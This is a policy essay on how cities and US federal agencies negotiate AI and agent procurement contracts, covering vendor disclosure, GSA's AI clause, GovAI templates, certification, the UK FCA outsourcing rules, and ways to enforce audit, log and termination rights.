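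A procurement director said that cities set cost thresholds to focus on the riskiest purchases. Price is a reasonable guide to risk for office furniture, but an agent on a $20 subscription could do a lot of damage if an employee connected it to the tax database. An IT leader in one city said the city had little way even to see what departments bought below the threshold. Another city sent everything through a central review, including donations.

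Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have negotiated. This saves months of work, but the city that joins the contract often adds no terms of its own. Vendors add AI features to software that cities already use, and employees in at least two cities told the researchers that vendors had refused to let the cities opt out. A city could therefore end up using an agent it never decided to buy.

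Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts.

### Vendors that refuse and staff who cannot test

Cities that do negotiate often don't know what to ask for. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance figures such as R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but could not tell whether the figures were good. When another city bought a chatbot, the risk of inaccurate answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use products behind a paywall. One contract entitled the city to five support calls, and several employees regretted their cities' terms only after problems appeared.

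Vendors did not always answer, even when cities asked better questions. Some cited intellectual property when they declined to complete questionnaires, and some would not say how accurate their products were for different demographic groups or whether they would train models on a city's data. Other vendors were more open. One disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, which helped a city avoid using them where they were inaccurate.

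The effect of a vendor's refusal to share information depended on who in the city could reject the product. One IT director cancelled a purchase after the vendor said basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", because city policy made AI review a condition of buying. In cities where reviewers could only advise, many purchases went ahead despite similar refusals. Giving reviewers a veto can therefore increase a city's bargaining power even if it doesn't buy more, though a veto helps less if only one vendor sells what the city needs.

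### A 200-person contractor in the middle

Vendors sometimes refuse a term because they could not comply with it. The law firm Baker Botts illustrated this in March 2026 with a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Under GSA's first draft of its AI clause, the company would have had to certify that the developer of its underlying model complied with the whole clause. But the company uses that model under a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate, so it would have made this commitment to the government without a matching one from the developer.

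If the developer did not comply, every invoice the company sent could breach the False Claims Act. Employees who know of a violation can sue on the government's behalf, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 such cases in the 2025 fiscal year. Baker Botts points out that these whistleblowers would sue the company that holds the contract, not the one that controls the technology.

This is close to the worst case for the company. A company is liable only if it knew its claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and the Supreme Court has held that a requirement is not material just because the government calls it material. The October version of the clause also requires less of the company.

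The company still has this problem if its tool sends VA documents to the developer's servers, because the developer then handles government data and has to accept the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, told GSA in August that major developers do not accept such terms from customers or sign individual statements of compliance. The company could avoid the problem by running a downloaded model on its own machines, if it can afford the hardware and staff.

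The Coalition also complained that contractors must warn the government when a change makes a model worse, even though they often hear about changes only if the developer publishes release notes. This complaint is weaker because, although contractors can't make the developer warn them, they can run the model on the same documents every week and compare the results. A buyer can reasonably ask for such checks from a vendor that says "we don't control the model."

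### Which industry arguments changed the federal clause

Larger companies raised similar points with GSA, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia objected to imposing duties on firms that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These firms may never see government data or even know that a contractor uses their models, so they could not comply, and contractors would have to avoid their models. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, and ACT (2026), which represents app developers, made the same objection.

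The October clause mostly adopts Nvidia's argument that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The exception is its requirements on foreign control. According to Will, contractors need not pass these requirements on for fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights, but the exemption does not cover models that publish only their weights.

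Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, argued that holding a platform provider responsible for those models was "irrational" and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA did not withdraw it, and was right to keep the contractor responsible, because an agency usually has no contract with the developer and would otherwise have no one to enforce the clause against.

The Coalition proposed a compromise under which a contractor would not be liable if a developer refused to cooperate. GSA made a smaller concession. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors can use documented due diligence to help demonstrate compliance, but they remain responsible for carrying out the clause.

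The Coalition feared that the clause would apply whenever a contractor's staff used AI to draft or summarise, and GSA excluded most internal use. The Coalition also wanted an exemption for AI features inside ordinary commercial software, but GSA expressly covered document and productivity tools. This coverage helps agencies whose existing software gains an agent through an update.

The argument about small firms had the least success. PSC asked for a phased timeline, and ACT wanted technical help for small businesses and duties that depended on the amount and sensitivity of the government data a model processed. The narrower scope benefits small firms that use AI only internally. But the clause took effect on 19 October, less than three weeks after *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) described it, so PSC evidently did not get the phased timeline.

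GSA conceded a good deal, even with the federal government's spending behind it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said parts of the final clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the public sector (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A supplier that rejects GSA's terms risks losing federal customers, whereas one that rejects a single city's terms can sell to other cities.

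### Shared templates and pooled purchasing

Cities can reduce that disadvantage by asking for the same terms. The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, now has more than 600 public bodies as members. It publishes a contract addendum that requires vendors to prepare for AI incidents, correct them and give the buyer a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts of GovAI's templates that mattered most to them. A vendor that receives different terms from each city has less reason to change its standard contract.

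GovAI also publishes an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data and testing. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Governments wanted to use the answers to assess risk, while vendors often treated the form as marketing or a low-risk chore. Many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need.

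Vendors had reason to be vague on the forms, because they worried about legal risk and competitors, and GovAI keeps completed forms in a public registry. GovAI's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate. GovAI can get vendors to submit a form because they need one to join the coalition, but it lacks the leverage to get good answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, then testing the product or bringing in an outside evaluator. Three of the researchers also worked on the study of seven cities, and the team took part in GovAI's activities for months, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

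A buyer could make the answers more reliable by attaching the FactSheet to the contract and having the vendor warrant that it is true. A false answer about testing would then be a breach of contract. Vendors would answer more cautiously, and some would say less, so the buyer might get better information by agreeing to keep their answers confidential.

Pooled purchasing goes further than a template because one buyer negotiates for many. GSA's OneGov programme does this for federal agencies, but its public announcements emphasise price. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a usage-based discount in September 2026, when the programme's agreements with some other AI companies were about to expire.

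Usage-based pricing can cause the same problem as the $1 deals, because an agency that uses the service lightly can recover little under a liability cap tied to fees. A pooled contract should set the cap in dollars and include the rights to logs and suspension that members could not get individually, since every member that joins also takes on any gaps in the contract.

The contractors' Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the leading model developers and publish a list of those it accepts. This would help the 200-person company more than any template, because GSA has more bargaining power with developers than the company does. It would also give agencies rights against the developers whose models they depend on.

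### Certificates and standards

Employees in the seven cities also wanted someone else to vet AI products, perhaps through independent certification. Contractors also like the idea. The Coalition asked GSA to accept existing evidence, such as SOC 2 reports (an accountant's assessment of a firm's controls), ISO 27001 security certificates, and authorisations from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

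These schemes deal mainly with security. A refund agent could run in a FedRAMP-authorised cloud and still pay people who were owed nothing. For a useful agent certificate, an assessor would test whether the stop button works, whether the log captures failed attempts and whether the agent stays within its permissions. The certificate would have to name the model version, tools and settings tested, and it would lose much of its value once someone changed them. Even a good certificate could not cover errors in the city's own database. But if an assessor had tested the stop button properly, 50 cities would not each need to test it.

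Reed and colleagues explain that under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the relevant EU standards, once they exist, will be presumed to comply with the Act. They are wary of the Act's detailed procedures because a regulator can easily check that a company tested its system and filed the documents without learning whether the system is safe. Whether certification helps buyers therefore depends on what the test measures.

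### Regulators that require buyers to ask

British financial firms get unusual access to their suppliers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not regulate most technology suppliers, but its outsourcing rules, known as SYSC 8, require financial firms to secure certain terms from them. The supplier must cooperate with the regulator and disclose developments that could materially affect its ability to do the work. It must also give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises where they need it to check compliance.

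Reed and colleagues report that outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms for financial firms. The rule works because a bank can't trade away its auditors' access, however badly it wants a product, and a supplier that refuses will face the same demand from the next bank. A city council usually has no such rule, so its negotiators can give up an audit right to close a deal.

Reed and colleagues predict that suppliers will resist such terms for AI agents, because the main risk is that an agent does something unexpected, and a supplier can hardly price a promise about behaviour it cannot predict. This argument is convincing for promises about results but much less so for access to records, because a vendor can log what an agent does without predicting it. Regulators could therefore start by requiring buyers to obtain logs, notice of changes and a means of suspending the agent,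 and leave promises about accuracy to negotiation. Microsoft, which sells agents, helped fund Reed and colleagues' research.

The British government can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then assess its own resilience every year, rehearse incidents and submit to an annual review. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. They also warned that foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies, and that regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what suppliers report. Designation would make a provider more resilient but would not compensate a bank whose agent made a bad payment.

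A legislature could apply the FCA's approach to local government by forbidding public bodies to buy agents for certain tasks unless the contract includes specified terms. Small towns would then get the same minimum terms as large ones. Some vendors might stop selling to small towns, at least until enough towns asked for those terms.

### Enforcing a right after signing

A buyer has to notice a breach before it can act on it. One of the seven cities wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor supplied no evaluations or advice on doing them, so staff devised their own measures. Four of the 19 employees said they evaluated products themselves. Seven thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job, although vendors have little incentive to report bad results. An audit right will go unused if each side leaves the checking to the other.

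The buyer may also prefer not to monitor the agent closely. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence that an organisation knew about a problem, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. A city that audits its refund agent and finds an 8% error rate has to act, and may have to explain why it didn't check sooner. Setting the audit dates in the contract would help, because nobody at the city would then have to decide to order an audit.

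If an audit finds a fault, the buyer needs the vendor to correct it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fairness Theatre* that adjusting the product's output is a poor substitute. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and a research version of an early warning system that predicts which students are likely to drop out. To imitate the restrictions of a vendor's contract, they left the model unchanged and tried six ways of making its results fairer to different groups.

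The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them, and two of the six favoured groups that were already better off. If advisers can see only 40 students, for example, a college that changes the threshold to include more international students must drop others from the list, and the model is no better at recognising who is struggling. The study simulated the contract and covered one college, so other systems may behave differently. But it gives buyers a good reason to ask for the right to have faults corrected as well as to find them.

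A vendor is more likely to cooperate if the buyer can leave. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the product's AI notetaker. Employees in other cities struggled even to switch off AI features in software their cities depended on. The Pentagon, with far more money and staff than any city, allowed up to six months to replace Claude. Agents may be harder to replace than a meeting app because a city has to reconnect each system, rewrite the agent's instructions and test everything again.

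Suing for damages can cost more than it recovers. Suppose the refund agent's vendor changes the model and tells the city three weeks late. The agent sends 1,000 refunds a week, and the share of wrong ones rises from 1% to 3%. Over three weeks, that is 60 extra wrong refunds of $450 each, or $27,000. If the city gets 70% of the money back from residents, it has lost $8,100. To recover that from the vendor, the city has to show that the new model caused the increase and that the city would have stopped the agent if it had known. An expert witness could easily charge more than $8,100.

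The parties can avoid this argument by agreeing on a sum in advance. At $400 for each day of delay, the vendor would owe $8,400 for the three weeks, and the city would only have to prove the dates. English and American courts generally enforce such sums if they are proportionate to the harm or to the interest they protect.

None of the disputes that Johnson and colleagues recount ended with a city using a contractual audit right or winning damages from an AI vendor. The best-known recent disputes also provide no example of a buyer using a contract to obtain an agent's records or compensation for its mistakes. Job applicants, not customers, sued Workday, and the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over a fault in the product. Buyers may have enforced such contracts out of public view, since OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes to private arbitration.

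The buyers in these accounts who got their way either refused to buy or stopped paying. A small city that can win only one concession should probably ask for the right to end the contract at any time and leave with its logs and a refund of prepaid fees, because it can use that right without proving that the vendor did anything wrong.
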